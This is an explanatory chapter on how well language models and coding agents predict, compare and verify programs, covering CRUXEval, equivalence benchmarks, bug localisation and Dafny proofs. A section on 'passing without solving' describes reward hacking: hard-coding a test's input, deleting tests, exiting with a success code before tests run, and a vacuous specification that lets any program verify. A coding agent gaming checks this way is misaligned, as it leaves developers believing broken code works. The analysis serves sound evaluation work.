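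Suppose the program for average orders is now a function, `averages(orders)`, that returns both averages. Someone adds a test for a month in which none of three clients ordered anything, and asks an agent to make it pass:

```
def test_quiet_month():
    assert averages([0, 0, 0]) == (0, 0)
```

1. The model issues a command to run the test. The result shows a division by zero on the line that computes the average over active clients.
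2. The model opens the file. It reasons that `clients` and `inactive` are both 3, so the line divides by their difference, 0.
3. It edits the code so that the division happens only if `inactive` is less than `clients`, and runs the test again. The division by zero has gone, but the function now stops at its last line, because nothing has given `active_average` a value.
4. It adds an `else` branch that sets `active_average` to 0. The test passes.
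5. It runs the project's other tests in case the edit has broken something else. They pass, and it stops.

The second error is typical. Running the code revealed it, so the agent could fix it without having predicted it. An agent can therefore succeed with a weaker understanding of a program than someone who has to get the change right by reading alone.

The loop resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, with the failing test as the counterexample. But a synthesizer's checker covers all possible inputs, while a test suite contains only the inputs somebody thought of, so passing it proves nothing about other inputs. Here no test covers `averages([])`, which still crashes, although range analysis caught that bug without running the program.

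In exchange, the agent can handle a wider range of tasks. A synthesizer needs a formula or a reference program to check against, and a small language to search. A language model can propose any edit in any common language, and can use an error message, a comment or a test name such as `test_quiet_month` as evidence of what people want. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) describes FixAudit, a system that brings the test-and-repair loop closer to the older synthesis method. One model reads the proposed program and writes tests aimed at its likely faults, and another repairs the program. Such tests should find more bugs than a fixed suite, but passing them does not prove that the program is correct.

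### Passing without solving

The quickest way to pass the test for a quiet month is to add two lines at the top of the function:

```
if orders == [0, 0, 0]:
    return 0, 0
```

The function would still crash in a quiet month with four clients. An agent with permission to edit every file could also delete the test. GenProg's random search had found similar shortcuts. Researchers call learning to score well without doing the task reward hacking. Reinforcement learning encourages it where tests are weak, because a shortcut that passes them earns the same reward as a real solution, and training makes both more likely.

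An even simpler shortcut works on some contest problems that ask only for YES or NO: if every test for a problem happens to have the answer YES, a program that always prints YES passes. Li and colleagues removed such problems from their evaluation data. The textbook's reward function gives a full score of 1 whenever the test run ends with the operating system's code for success, so a program can earn that score by ending the run with that code before any test has started. The textbook calls its code a teaching skeleton and warns that real systems need a hardened sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running untrusted programs. A sandbox protects the computer but would not by itself correct the score.

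DeepSeek chose tests and fixed rules for its reasoning tasks, rather than a second neural network that judges answers, partly to avoid this problem. The company had found that models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs. Tests are harder to exploit, and better tests help further. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a model trained with more thorough tests wrote better code.

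Thorough tests are hard to produce because someone has to know the right output for each new input. Li and colleagues generated theirs by altering existing inputs at random and running 30 correct human solutions on each, keeping an input only if all 30 gave the same output. Adding these tests and removing poorly tested problems cut the share of accepted programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%. The method requires existing correct solutions, which new software doesn't have.

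## Can current models predict what a program does when it runs?

Coding agents can fix errors they didn't predict, so researchers test prediction separately. In output prediction, a model must state a program's output on a given input without running the code. The best models of late 2025 could do this almost every time for short Python functions. Earlier models did worse on long programs, and most did far worse when researchers changed the meanings of familiar symbols.

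### From nine-digit sums to CRUXEval

In *Learning to Execute* (2014), Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever trained a recurrent neural network, which reads text one character at a time and has a fixed amount of memory, to write the number a short program prints. They generated the programs at random, using arithmetic, variables, "if" and simple loops. A program might set a variable to 8584, add 920 to it eight times and print the result, 15,944. The network learned to add two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. The scoring was generous, because the network received the correct earlier digits before predicting each new one, so a mistake in one digit couldn't affect the next.

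A person working out what a program prints usually writes down each variable's value along the way. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to do the same. This worked better than predicting the output directly, as Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) recount in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*.

The standard test today is CRUXEval, which Alex Gu and colleagues published in January 2024. It has 800 short Python functions, each with one input. Its prompt includes this worked example:

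```
def f(s):
    return s + "a"

assert f("x9j") == ??
```

The model must replace the question marks with the exact output, which here is "x9ja". Most of the functions are harder than this one, with loops, lists or several operations on text. The best model in the original study, GPT-4, got 81% right when it reasoned before answering. Within two years, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 99%.

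### Ten new inputs for each function

CRUXEval's questions and answers are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Spiess and colleagues therefore made new questions from the same functions. Their software altered each input while keeping its type, so a list of numbers stayed a list of numbers. It then ran the function on the new input to get the correct output. They kept the 684 functions for which they could make ten new inputs that didn't cause an error, and tested 14 models on them.

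In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the original inputs and changed the code without changing what it does. One set of changes renamed everything, using names that are common in popular Python projects but irrelevant to the function. The other changed the structure, for example by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop or adding lines that never run. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the three commercial models and for Nemotron 14B, an open model that Nvidia trained to reason about code. The third column is the share of functions for which the model got every input right.

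| Model | Original inputs | Altered inputs | Every input right | Renamed code | Restructured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 | 93.9 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 | 75.8 | 76.4 |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.3 | 65.1 | 33.5 | 66.1 | 57.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro's score barely changed, so memorised answers can't explain that score. It was also the only model whose accuracy did not fall as programs made more decisions, such as whether to repeat a loop or which branch of an "if" to take. For all 14 models combined, accuracy fell from 59% on runs with at most one decision to 34% on runs with more than 27.

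GPT-5.2 scored almost 20 points lower on the altered inputs. If its errors had been spread at random, it would have got all ten altered inputs right for only about 10% of the functions. It did so for 56%, so it predicted many functions reliably and its errors were concentrated in others.

### Did GPT-5.2 remember the answers?

Some of the altered inputs made functions stop with an error, and Spiess and colleagues tested these separately. With CRUXEval's own prompt, which has instructions for predicting output values but not errors, GPT-5.2 predicted the right error only 15% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction and an example about errors, GPT-5.2's score rose to 81% and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 49% to 98%. Most of the models' apparent failure to understand errors therefore came from the wording of the prompt.

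The researchers then combined the new wording with an instruction to track the type of every variable, and retested the models on inputs that the functions run on normally. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as before. Although only the prompt had changed, GPT-5.2's score fell slightly on the altered inputs, from 79.6% to 76.0%, and much further on the original inputs, from 99.1% to 76.2%.

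Spiess and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 now wrongly predicted an error in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. False alarms at that rate could explain the small loss on altered inputs but not the 23-point loss on the originals. The researchers do not explain the rest.

Memorised answers would explain GPT-5.2's scores well. The model scored 99% only when the code, the input and the prompt all matched the published benchmark. Changing any one of them lowered the score to 75–80%, which may be the model's accuracy without memorised answers. The model could have memorised the benchmark, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page gives a knowledge cutoff of August 2025, about 20 months after CRUXEval appeared. This evidence is circumstantial, however. A more direct test would be to give the model the original prompt with the body of each function removed and see how often it still produced the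 right output.

GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, surprisingly did worse than the small and cheap GPT-5 Nano. Spiess and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have compressed GPT-5 Nano in a way that also made it less prone to overfitting. A simpler explanation is that the two models ran with different reasoning settings, because the researchers used the defaults. GPT-5.2's default reasoning effort is "none", so it writes no reasoning before it answers, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* documentation gives "medium" as the default for models older than GPT-5.1, which include GPT-5 Nano. CRUXEval's prompt also forbids any extra text in the answer, including reasoning.

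GPT-5.2 probably had to answer at once, while GPT-5 Nano could work through the code first. This is an inference from the documentation, because the paper doesn't report the setting. If it is right, GPT-5.2 correctly predicted the output in more than three-quarters of unfamiliar cases without reasoning first, which is impressive. In that case, the results don't show how well it could trace code with time to reason. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* now recommends newer models for demanding work, and these results may not apply to them.

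### When plus means minus

The altered inputs did not change the rules of Python. A model may have learned those rules as general procedures, or it may have learned strong associations between symbols and results, such as between "+" and a larger number. Both would lead to the same answers on ordinary code.

To separate them, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, changed the rules of a small C-like language with whole numbers, "if" and loops. Each prompt contained a program and a complete set of formal rules for running it. In one version of the rules, symbols swapped meanings: plus with minus, times with divide, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". Under these rules, 7 + 3 is 4, and a program like `larger`, which picks its output with the test `a >= b`, returns the smaller number. In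 another version, the symbols came from the script of Caucasian Albanian, an extinct language, so models had hardly any associations to draw on.

The researchers first checked that the models could read the rules. When asked to match each rule to a description in English, most models scored close to 100%. Then they asked for the final values of all the variables in 162 programs that people had written, with a typical length of 19 lines. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the models:

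| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 77 | 2 | 48 |

The last two columns provide the most informative comparison. Both versions gave the models new rules, but the swapped version also conflicted with what they had learned in training. QwQ 32B followed the new rules 86% of the time when the symbols were unfamiliar, but only 7% of the time when they were familiar, so habit must account for much of the failure. Writing out the reasoning didn't help Llama, presumably because each step repeated the old meaning.

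The paper's title overstates the results, though, since Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only one point when the meanings changed. Scores also depend on how the rules are written. In a second notation, which takes larger steps, QwQ 32B scored 71% with swapped meanings, and o3-mini's score dropped to 41%. A model that ignored the rules would not be affected by their notation in this way.

Even the best models did worse on long programs. The researchers also generated random programs, typically almost 800 lines long. With the usual meanings, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 69% of these right and GPT-5-mini got 55%. With swapped meanings, the scores were 39% and 17%. Both models did slightly better on these programs when the prompt did not include the formal rules.

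The hardest task was to write the full trace, which lists every rule in the order it applies and the values of the variables after every step. Only four of the 11 models got any traces completely right, even on the short programs, and the best score was 35%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores were low mostly because the test is strict. A typical trace had 20 steps, and a model that got each step right 95% of the time would produce a perfect trace only about 36% of the time. Habitual reliance on the usual meanings explains little of Gemini's difficulty, because it scored 32% with those meanings and 35% with the swapped ones.

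In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) gave models a task that didn't need long answers. The models only had to judge whether a program would run without an error and, if not, name the rule it broke. The errors included dividing by zero and using a variable before declaring it. If the symbols for multiplication and division swap meanings, for example, x / 0 becomes harmless and x * 0 becomes an error. The models did especially badly with changed meanings on this task too, so the length of a trace can't be the only difficulty. However, the study tested only open models.

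The 11 models in the first study also date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest were GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The strongest followed swapped rules on short programs, so newer models may well do so too. People rarely write code in which plus means minus, but Python lets programmers define what "+" does for a new kind of object, and Thimmaiah and colleagues give a short example in which it subtracts.

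### Training a model on execution

Most language models learn about running code indirectly, from text people have written about it. Meta's Code World Model, released in September 2025, learned from records of programs running. *CWM* argues that ordinary training teaches a model what code looks like, but a programmer also needs to know what each line does to the variables.

To collect the records, Meta's researchers ran Python code and saved the local variables before every line. For `larger(3, 5)`, leaving out some markers, the record looks like this:

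| Variables before the line | Line that runs |
|---|---|
| a = 3, b = 5 | `if a >= b:` |
| unchanged | `return b` |

The record ends with the returned value, 5. During training, the model saw the source code and learned to predict the rest of the record, both the values and the next line to run. The data included traces of more than 120 million functions, of contest solutions, and of the tests in more than 21,000 software projects. Another language model rewrote 75 million traces as explanations in English. The model was also trained on 3 million records of agents fixing software, where it learned to predict both the agents' commands and the computer's responses.

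The finished model has 32 billion parameters and scored 94.3% on CRUXEval's output questions. It scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro, but anyone can download it and study how it fails.

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) reports that a model got 85.0% of the CRUXEval benchmark right when it had to answer by writing out the program's execution trace. Nearly three-quarters of its wrong answers were on functions that return text, although these make up less than half of the benchmark. To find out whether text itself was the problem, Rahmani built programs by nesting simple functions inside one another. For numbers, lists and five other kinds of data, the model was right on all 70 programs with five nested functions. For text, its accuracy fell from 75% with two nested functions to 25% with five.

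This decline is larger than small independent errors would produce. The model got the individual text functions right about 95% of the time, so five in a row should have succeeded about 79% of the time. Rahmani attributes the difference to the way software divides text into tokens, which depends on the surrounding characters. The separator "-." is a single token when it stands alone, but in "a-.-.b" the same characters fall into different tokens, so a model splitting the text there can't find the separator by looking for its token. Each operation can change the tokens again, which would make the next one harder. The text does divide into tokens this way, but the experiment doesn't prove that this caused the errors. A person would find simple programs that work character by character easy, so this weakness may have little to do with understanding programs.

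Long traces caused two other problems. First, the model sometimes ran out of tokens. Rahmani allowed it 8,000, which was too few for 4% of the questions from HumanEval, although most of those functions are short. Second, the model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines on programs that only shuffle values among five variables, with lines such as `a, b, c, d, e = b, c, a, e, d`, though it did well on short programs of this kind. GPT-5, which Rahmani tested for comparison, also got worse as the programs grew.

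The model usually failed because it wrote down the wrong next line of the program, even though the program was in its prompt, and not because it misapplied a shuffle. Every value after that was wrong too. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model still tracked the values correctly in 90% of programs with 128 lines. This help resembles Zaremba and Sutskever's generous scoring, but here it shows that the model had learned what the lines do and failed to keep track of which line came next.

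It is less certain whether training on traces improves other work with code. *CWM* presents early examples in which the model checks its own programs by predicting their results. Rahmani cites studies with mixed findings, including one in which models produced accurate traces but became only slightly better at writing code.

### A debugger without a computer

Writing out every step is wasteful when a programmer only wants one variable's value at one point. A debugger provides such values by pausing a running program at a chosen line and showing its variables. Beck and colleagues trained models to imitate a debugger. Given some code and a command such as "continue to line 40", the models predict the variables' values at that point without writing the steps in between.

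Their strongest model was Meta's, with extra training on debugger commands. It predicted 83.2% of CRUXEval outputs correctly when the command specified the line that returns the result, and 77.9% when the model had to find that line itself. A model with 1.8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on debugger records alone, scored 57.7% and 48.0%. Both models became less accurate as they had to skip more steps, and the small one's accuracy fell faster. GPT-5.2's score of about 76% on reworded questions is similar to the Meta model's scores, which fits the idea that GPT-5.2 was also predicting the answer without working through the steps.

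Beck and colleagues found that the models usually correctly predicted which line would run next, and that most errors were in the values of variables. Rahmani found the opposite in the long shuffling programs. The difference is probably due to the programs. The lines in an ordinary function differ, so the next one is easy to identify, but it is easy to lose count among 128 nearly identical lines.

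The models can also work backwards from a result by proposing an input that would have produced it. An ordinary debugger can step backwards only through a run it has already recorded. The strongest model found a working input for 66.5% of CRUXEval functions. Often more than one input is correct. For example, many different lists become the same list when sorted.

### What the hidden states contain

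Right answers alone don't show whether a model keeps track of a program's variables internally. Jin and Rinard used probes to recover a robot's position from the hidden states of a small language model, which suggests that a network can do so. The probes became more accurate as the language model trained.

As a control, they trained new probes with the meanings of the instructions changed, a method Thimmaiah and colleagues later applied to whole models. The new meanings were no harder to learn, so if the hidden states had contained only the instructions and the probe had to compute the position itself, the new probes should have done as well as the original ones. The new probes did worse, as would be expected if they had to undo the original meanings before applying the new ones.

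The control shows that the language model represented something about what the instructions do, but not that it used this information when it wrote a program. To show that it did, researchers would have to change the position recorded inside the network and see whether the output changed to match.

Work on larger models has only partly extended this finding. Silva, Tu and Monperrus probed coding agents working on real software, but only for one yes-or-no fact, whether the code currently passed its tests. A model could represent that without tracking the value of any variable, for instance by recognising code that looks unfinished. *From Brewing to Resolution* describes a gap between holding an answer in the hidden states and being able to use it. This gap may be one reason models do better when they write out intermediate values, since a written value is available to every later step.

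OpenAI and Google don't release the hidden states of GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, so there is no public evidence from inside the models that predict outputs best. The case that these models understand programs therefore depends on tests that alter the inputs, the code or the rules. Gemini 3 Pro did well with altered inputs and altered code, and its predecessor did well with altered rules as long as the programs were short.

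### Does prediction matter if an agent can run the code?

One view is that an agent doesn't need to predict the outputs tested in CRUXEval, because a computer can run one of these functions in a fraction of a second and give the right answer every time, including for text. Beck and colleagues' best model got about one output in six wrong. Coding agents already use their tools to avoid tracing code, as a sensible programmer would.

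Some code can't be run, however, because it is unfinished or depends on a database, a machine or another company's service that the agent can't reach. Other code may be dangerous to run, such as a script that deletes old customer records. Beck et al. and *CWM* both give missing or restricted environments as a reason to simulate execution. Simulation is less promising for code that takes hours to run, because writing out the trace would take even longer, and predictions that skip ahead become less accurate the more steps they skip.

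Prediction also matters before and after a run. The agent that fixed the test for a quiet month had to decide which line to change before it could run anything new. After a run, a programmer needs an expected result, such as 5 for `larger`, to recognize that an output of 3 means something is wrong. Spiess and colleagues similarly note that developers maintaining code have to predict results to diagnose failures and restructure code safely.

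When code is available and safe to run, an agent should run it, so a model that correctly predicts 99% of outputs has little advantage over one that predicts 80%. Accurate prediction helps more when the agent has to choose which tests to run. A program that handles dates has too many possible inputs to test them all, and an agent that can't anticipate a problem on 29 February has no reason to test that date.

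## Can current models reason about all of a program's inputs?

Predicting a program's output requires following only one run, but judging whether a rewrite is safe, or finding a bug by reading, requires reasoning about every possible run. Models from 2024 and early 2025 often failed at this. Newer models do well on short programs, but there is less evidence about long ones.

Suppose a shop delivers large orders free. These two functions count the orders that qualify:

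```
def count_a(orders, limit):
    return sum(1 for order in orders if order >= limit)

def count_b(orders, limit):
    return sum(1 for order in orders if order > limit)
```

For orders of 20, 65 and 80 and a limit of 50, both functions return 2. They differ only when an order is exactly 50, which `count_a` includes and `count_b` leaves out. A model could predict both outputs correctly on thousands of inputs without being tested on such a case. If a tester picks ten order values at random from the whole numbers up to a million, the chance that any of them equals the limit is about 1 in 100,000. To tell the functions apart, a reader has to work out an input on which they differ. Showing that two functions are equivalent is harder still, because no number of matching outputs is enough to prove it. *LongHarness Bench* (2026), where the task is to find all the equivalent pairs among 200 Python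 programs, includes programs that differ in just this way.

### Judging equivalence

In *EquiBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, half of them equivalent. No procedure can decide equivalence in general, so the researchers built the pairs using methods that determined in advance whether the two programs were equivalent.

The C pairs came from randomly generated programs. A compiler's analysis found dead code, which has no effect on the program, so deleting it gave an equivalent program. Deleting live code gave a different one. For CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips, a compiler arranged the same calculation in several ways. The pairs in x86-64 assembly, which spells out a processor's individual instructions, came from STOKE's random search. A pair counted as equivalent if a verifier proved the two programs equivalent, and as different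 if they gave different results on a test.

The Python pairs came from programming contests. Two accepted solutions to the same problem counted as equivalent, while an accepted solution and a rejected one counted as different. These labels are the least certain, because incorrect programs sometimes pass the contest tests.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50:

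| Difference between the programs | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Average of 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted code (C) | 68.8 | 52.2 | 43.2 | 47.9 |
| Rearranged calculation (CUDA) | 59.0 | 61.0 | 49.5 | 52.4 |
| Optimised instructions (x86-64) | 84.5 | 78.2 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Different algorithm (Python) | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.0 | 67.3 |
| Renamed variables (Python) | 88.2 | 91.5 | 87.0 | 76.4 |
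| Both of these (Python) | 83.2 | 78.0 | 73.8 | 67.0 |
| All pairs | 78.0 | 73.5 | 65.0 | 62.8 |

The average model scored slightly below chance on the C pairs. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to deep changes in structure, but length probably matters too. The C and CUDA programs average 541 and 437 lines, while the assembly programs average 14. STOKE also restructures the assembly code drastically, yet o3-mini judged 84.5% of those pairs correctly.

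The errors show that the models rely heavily on how programs look. In CUDA, o3-mini correctly classified only 27.5% of equivalent pairs but 90.5% of inequivalent ones. o1-mini correctly classified 2.5% and 99%, respectively. A system that answered "different" whenever two programs looked different would score about the same. The inequivalent CUDA pairs also look different because they perform different calculations, so high scores on them are weak evidence of reasoning.

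A model can also wrongly judge two programs equivalent because they look similar. After o3-mini correctly judged one pair of CUDA programs equivalent, the researchers deleted an instruction that makes parallel threads wait for one another, which allowed a thread to read data before another had finished writing it. The model still called the programs equivalent. When a hint mentioned the missing instruction, the model changed its answer and explained the fault accurately, so it evidently knew the rule but hadn't checked for a violation.

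The newest model in that study, o3-mini, dates from January 2025. A later test suggests that the easiest part of the problem is nearly solved. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) made one to five small edits to short introductory Python programs. Some edits preserve behaviour, such as renaming a variable, and others change it, such as swapping plus and minus. Qwen3-235B, an open model, correctly judged whether the two programs were equivalent in 99.7% of 4,500 pairs. It scored 88% with neither written reasoning nor a worked example, and written reasoning accounted for much of the improvement.

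A model can reach the correct verdict without identifying the correct reason. Mistral-Small-24B judged 94.7% of the pairs correctly, but when Saghatchian and colleagues asked which kind of edit had changed a program's behaviour, it was right only 54.4% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B did best on that question, at 97.1%, but it listed all the edits in a valid order for only 39.3% of the pairs. No model exceeded 1.1% on that task when there were five edits. Listing the edits is a stricter test than most programming requires, since someone can understand two programs without reconstructing the steps that led from one to the other. None of the five models tested was among the strongest of 2026.

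### Equivalence across programming languages

A model that mainly compares text should do worse on pairs of programs in different languages, because they share less text. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, using human-written contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. For each of 500 problems, they took two correct solutions and one incorrect one in each language, and asked nine models to judge equivalence for every kind of pairing.

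The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, did about as well across languages as within them:

| Pairs | Same language | Different languages |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 80–84% | 81–85% |
| Not equivalent | 83–93% | 87–93% |

The difficulty of the contest problem mattered far more. The share of equivalent pairs that o4-mini recognised fell from 83% on the easiest problems to 54% on the hardest, and the share of inequivalent pairs that it wrongly judged equivalent rose from 5.5% to 33%. Similarity had a smaller effect. Pairs with more similar code were somewhat more likely to be judged equivalent, even after Sun and colleagues controlled for difficulty, length and whether the pair was actually equivalent. But actual equivalence was by far the strongest predictor of the model's answer. Several smaller models barely distinguished equivalent pairs from inequivalent ones, and Mistral 7B judged nearly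 every pair equivalent.

When the researchers asked o4-mini about each of 900 pairs three times, it also gave inconsistent answers for 18% of them. They then gave 81 pairs that it repeatedly got wrong to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both newer models solved 19 of these, and all three models failed on 24. Some pairs are therefore still hard for newer models, but this test doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers chose only pairs that o4-mini had failed.

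Some of the apparent failures also came from errors in the benchmark. The researchers examined 72 of the failures by hand and traced 17 to problems with the expected answers. The rule for labelling pairs is one likely source of these errors. A solution counted as incorrect if it failed a contest's tests for any reason, including running too slowly, but a slow program can give the same outputs as a fast one.

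### Finding a bug after a harmless change

A programmer looking for a bug compares what the code does with what it should do, so changes that don't affect its behaviour shouldn't affect the answer. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*. They took 1,307 Python and Java programs with descriptions in English, inserted a one-line bug, such as a loop that runs once too often, and asked a model which line was wrong. If it answered correctly, they changed the faulty program without altering its behaviour and asked again. In 78% of these cases, the model no longer found the bug.

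The ten models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and QwQ 32B. After variables were given misleading names, the models found on average 29% of the bugs they had found before. The average was 26% after misleading comments were added and 20% after dead code was added. Reordering the functions in Java programs, without adding or renaming anything, reduced accuracy by 83%. Of the bugs that models found, 56% were in the first quarter of a program and only 6% were in the last quarter.

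People also use names and comments to work out what code is for, so a false comment isn't an entirely fair test. Dead code and the order of functions are fairer tests, and the models did worse on those.

Still, the 78% probably overstates the effect of the changes. Most of the models found fewer than half the bugs even in the original programs. Haroon and colleagues retested each model only on the bugs it had found, and a model that finds a given bug half the time will often miss it on a second attempt, even in unchanged code.

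In October 2026 Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, ran a similar test on three current models. They put 610 one-line bugs into solutions to problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and rewrote each faulty program in up to five ways. These are the percentages of bugs that the models found by reading alone:

| Model | Original programs | Rewritten programs |
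|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 98.8 | 97.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.2 | 96.7 |

By the earlier study's measure, even GPT-6 Luna lost at most about 3.4% of the bugs it had found. Renaming variables made almost no difference, and neither did adding enough dead code and irrelevant comments to make the programs five times as long.

The two studies aren't directly comparable. LeetCode problems are precisely stated and widely published, and even among the hard problems, half the solutions had 19 lines or fewer, whereas the programs in the earlier study averaged 250 lines. Daxerer and colleagues also used neutral names and comments instead of misleading ones, and they didn't reorder functions. Their results show that dead code no longer confuses strong models in short programs, but not how the same models would do on a long file with false comments.

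One weakness persisted in two of the three models. Some of the rewrites turned conditions such as `x > 0` into equivalent double negatives such as `not (not x > 0)`. In about 70% of the new errors on these programs, the models wrongly identified a double negative as the bug, though such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. Double negatives were reasonable to suspect, because some of the inserted bugs added or removed a "not". But the models sometimes judged these lines by their odd appearance, when working out what the code does would have ruled them out. Letting the models run the code removed most of these errors.

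Studies of program repair tell us less about current models. *HEJ-Robust* (2026) found that models fixed fewer bugs after meaning-preserving changes to the code, but it tested only fine-tuned versions of two older model families, PLBART and CodeT5. For output prediction, the best evidence that the problem affects a recent flagship model is the drop that Spiess and colleagues measured in GPT-5.2, though the model may have answered without reasoning first.

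### Writing a formal specification

Another way to test whether a model has considered every input is to give it a program and ask for a formal specification. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called FormalBench. A good specification must be consistent, meaning true of everything the program does, and complete, meaning it leaves out none of the behaviour. The formula for `larger` is both, but it would be incomplete without the condition that the output equals a or b.

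Models did well on programs with simple branches and badly on programs with loops, even with elaborate prompts. Loops are harder because the number of passes depends on the input, so a model can't list the cases and needs a loop invariant instead. In the program that averages orders, one invariant is that `total` equals the sum of the orders read so far. The models also became less reliable after changes to the programs that preserved their meaning. Prompts that showed the models common mistakes and asked for repairs improved their success rate by 25%.

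FormalBench first appeared in March 2025, so its results describe older models. The same is true of *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025), which tested whether models could work out the types of functions, a weaker kind of specification. When helpful names were removed, the best commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 55.9% right. Weak results on either test are therefore poor evidence about the models of late 2026, particularly because models have become so much better at finding bugs since then.

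### Code that comes with a proof

A model's conclusions about all inputs would matter less if something reliable could check them. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes the arrangement. The model writes a program, a formal specification and a proof that the program meets it, and a separate checker accepts or rejects the result. In many tests, people supply the specification and the model writes only the rest. Here is `larger` in Dafny, a language designed for this:

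```
method Larger(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b && (m == a || m == b)
{
  if a >= b { m := a; } else { m := b; }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. Dafny turns the program and this line into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, which checks them for every pair of whole numbers, as in counterexample-guided synthesis. This example needs nothing more, but a program with a loop usually needs an invariant, which the model must write. If the solver can't complete the proof, the model receives the error and tries again. Verus works similarly for Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. In Lean, the model writes the proof as a series of steps.

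Deductive synthesis also produced programs with proofs, but it had to find the program through logical inference. Here the model can guess, and a wrong guess is harmless if the checker rejects it. The checker also doesn't depend on the model's understanding of the code. A model that misjudges an edge case like the one in `count_b` will fail to prove that the function counts orders of at least the limit.

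Success rates depend heavily on the language and on how much the model has to write. In DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs, the model must restore hints that the solver needs and that have been removed. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best result rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for the strongest single model in a later one. For about 96% of the programs, at least one model in the later study succeeded.

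Writing both a program and its proof is harder than writing the proof alone. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a collection of more than 12,000 problems that require both, each with a formal specification in Dafny, Verus or Lean. When the collection appeared, models had the least success in Lean, at 27%. That rate is a baseline, since it doesn't reflect more elaborate search methods or later improvements. Progress in Verus is hard to track because it has no equally established benchmark.

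*AxDafny* (2026) tested an agent on programming contest problems, letting it revise its work after each rejection. The agent produced verified programs for 52 of 100 problems of medium difficulty. When the researchers translated these 52 into Python and ran them on the contests' ordinary tests, only six passed. Another 44 were too slow and two used too much memory. The translation may account for some of the slowness, but the specifications had no speed requirements, so a slow program could satisfy them.

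None of the 52 failed because of a wrong answer. This is encouraging, but the result depended on specifications that described the contest problems correctly. A model that writes its own specification can make the proof easier by specifying less. For example, adding the line `requires a > b && b > a` to `Larger` would limit the specification to inputs that satisfy both conditions. No such inputs exist, so Dafny would accept any program, including one that always returns 7. *SkillForge* (2026) therefore reports two scores for its Dafny programs, one for passing the checker and a stricter one for also being equivalent to a reference program. New software usually has no reference program.

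A specification written in good faith can still be wrong. Both functions that count orders for free delivery could be proved correct, `count_a` against a specification that includes orders of exactly the limit and `count_b` against one that includes only orders above it. If the shop has advertised free delivery "on orders over £50", a customer who spends exactly £50 may still expect it, so somebody has to ask the shop which rule it meant.

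## Do coding agents understand the codebases they change?

The programs in most of these tests fit on a few pages, but everyday software can run to thousands of files, and coding agents now write much of it. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 13,000 real sessions with coding agents, in 37% of which the agent wrote virtually all the code that went into the project. Agents do well when they make one clearly described change to working code. They do much worse when they have to build on their own earlier changes, largely because they rarely notice their earlier mistakes.

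### What a large codebase demands

Suppose the shop gives free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and decides to limit it to orders above £50. The rule may appear in the checkout, on the basket page, in the confirmation email and in the monthly report, written differently each time. A programmer has to find all four places, then work out which other functions use the results of that code. The project may also follow conventions that nobody wrote down. If it stores prices in pence, a new line that compares the order total with 50 will set the threshold at 50p and give almost everyone free delivery.

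*ContextBench* (2026) gives an idea of how much code a typical fix depends on. For 1,136 fixes in 66 projects, human experts marked the existing code that an agent would need to see. The total came to 522,115 lines, or about 460 lines per fix, spread over roughly 20 classes and functions. (A class is a named group of related functions and data.)

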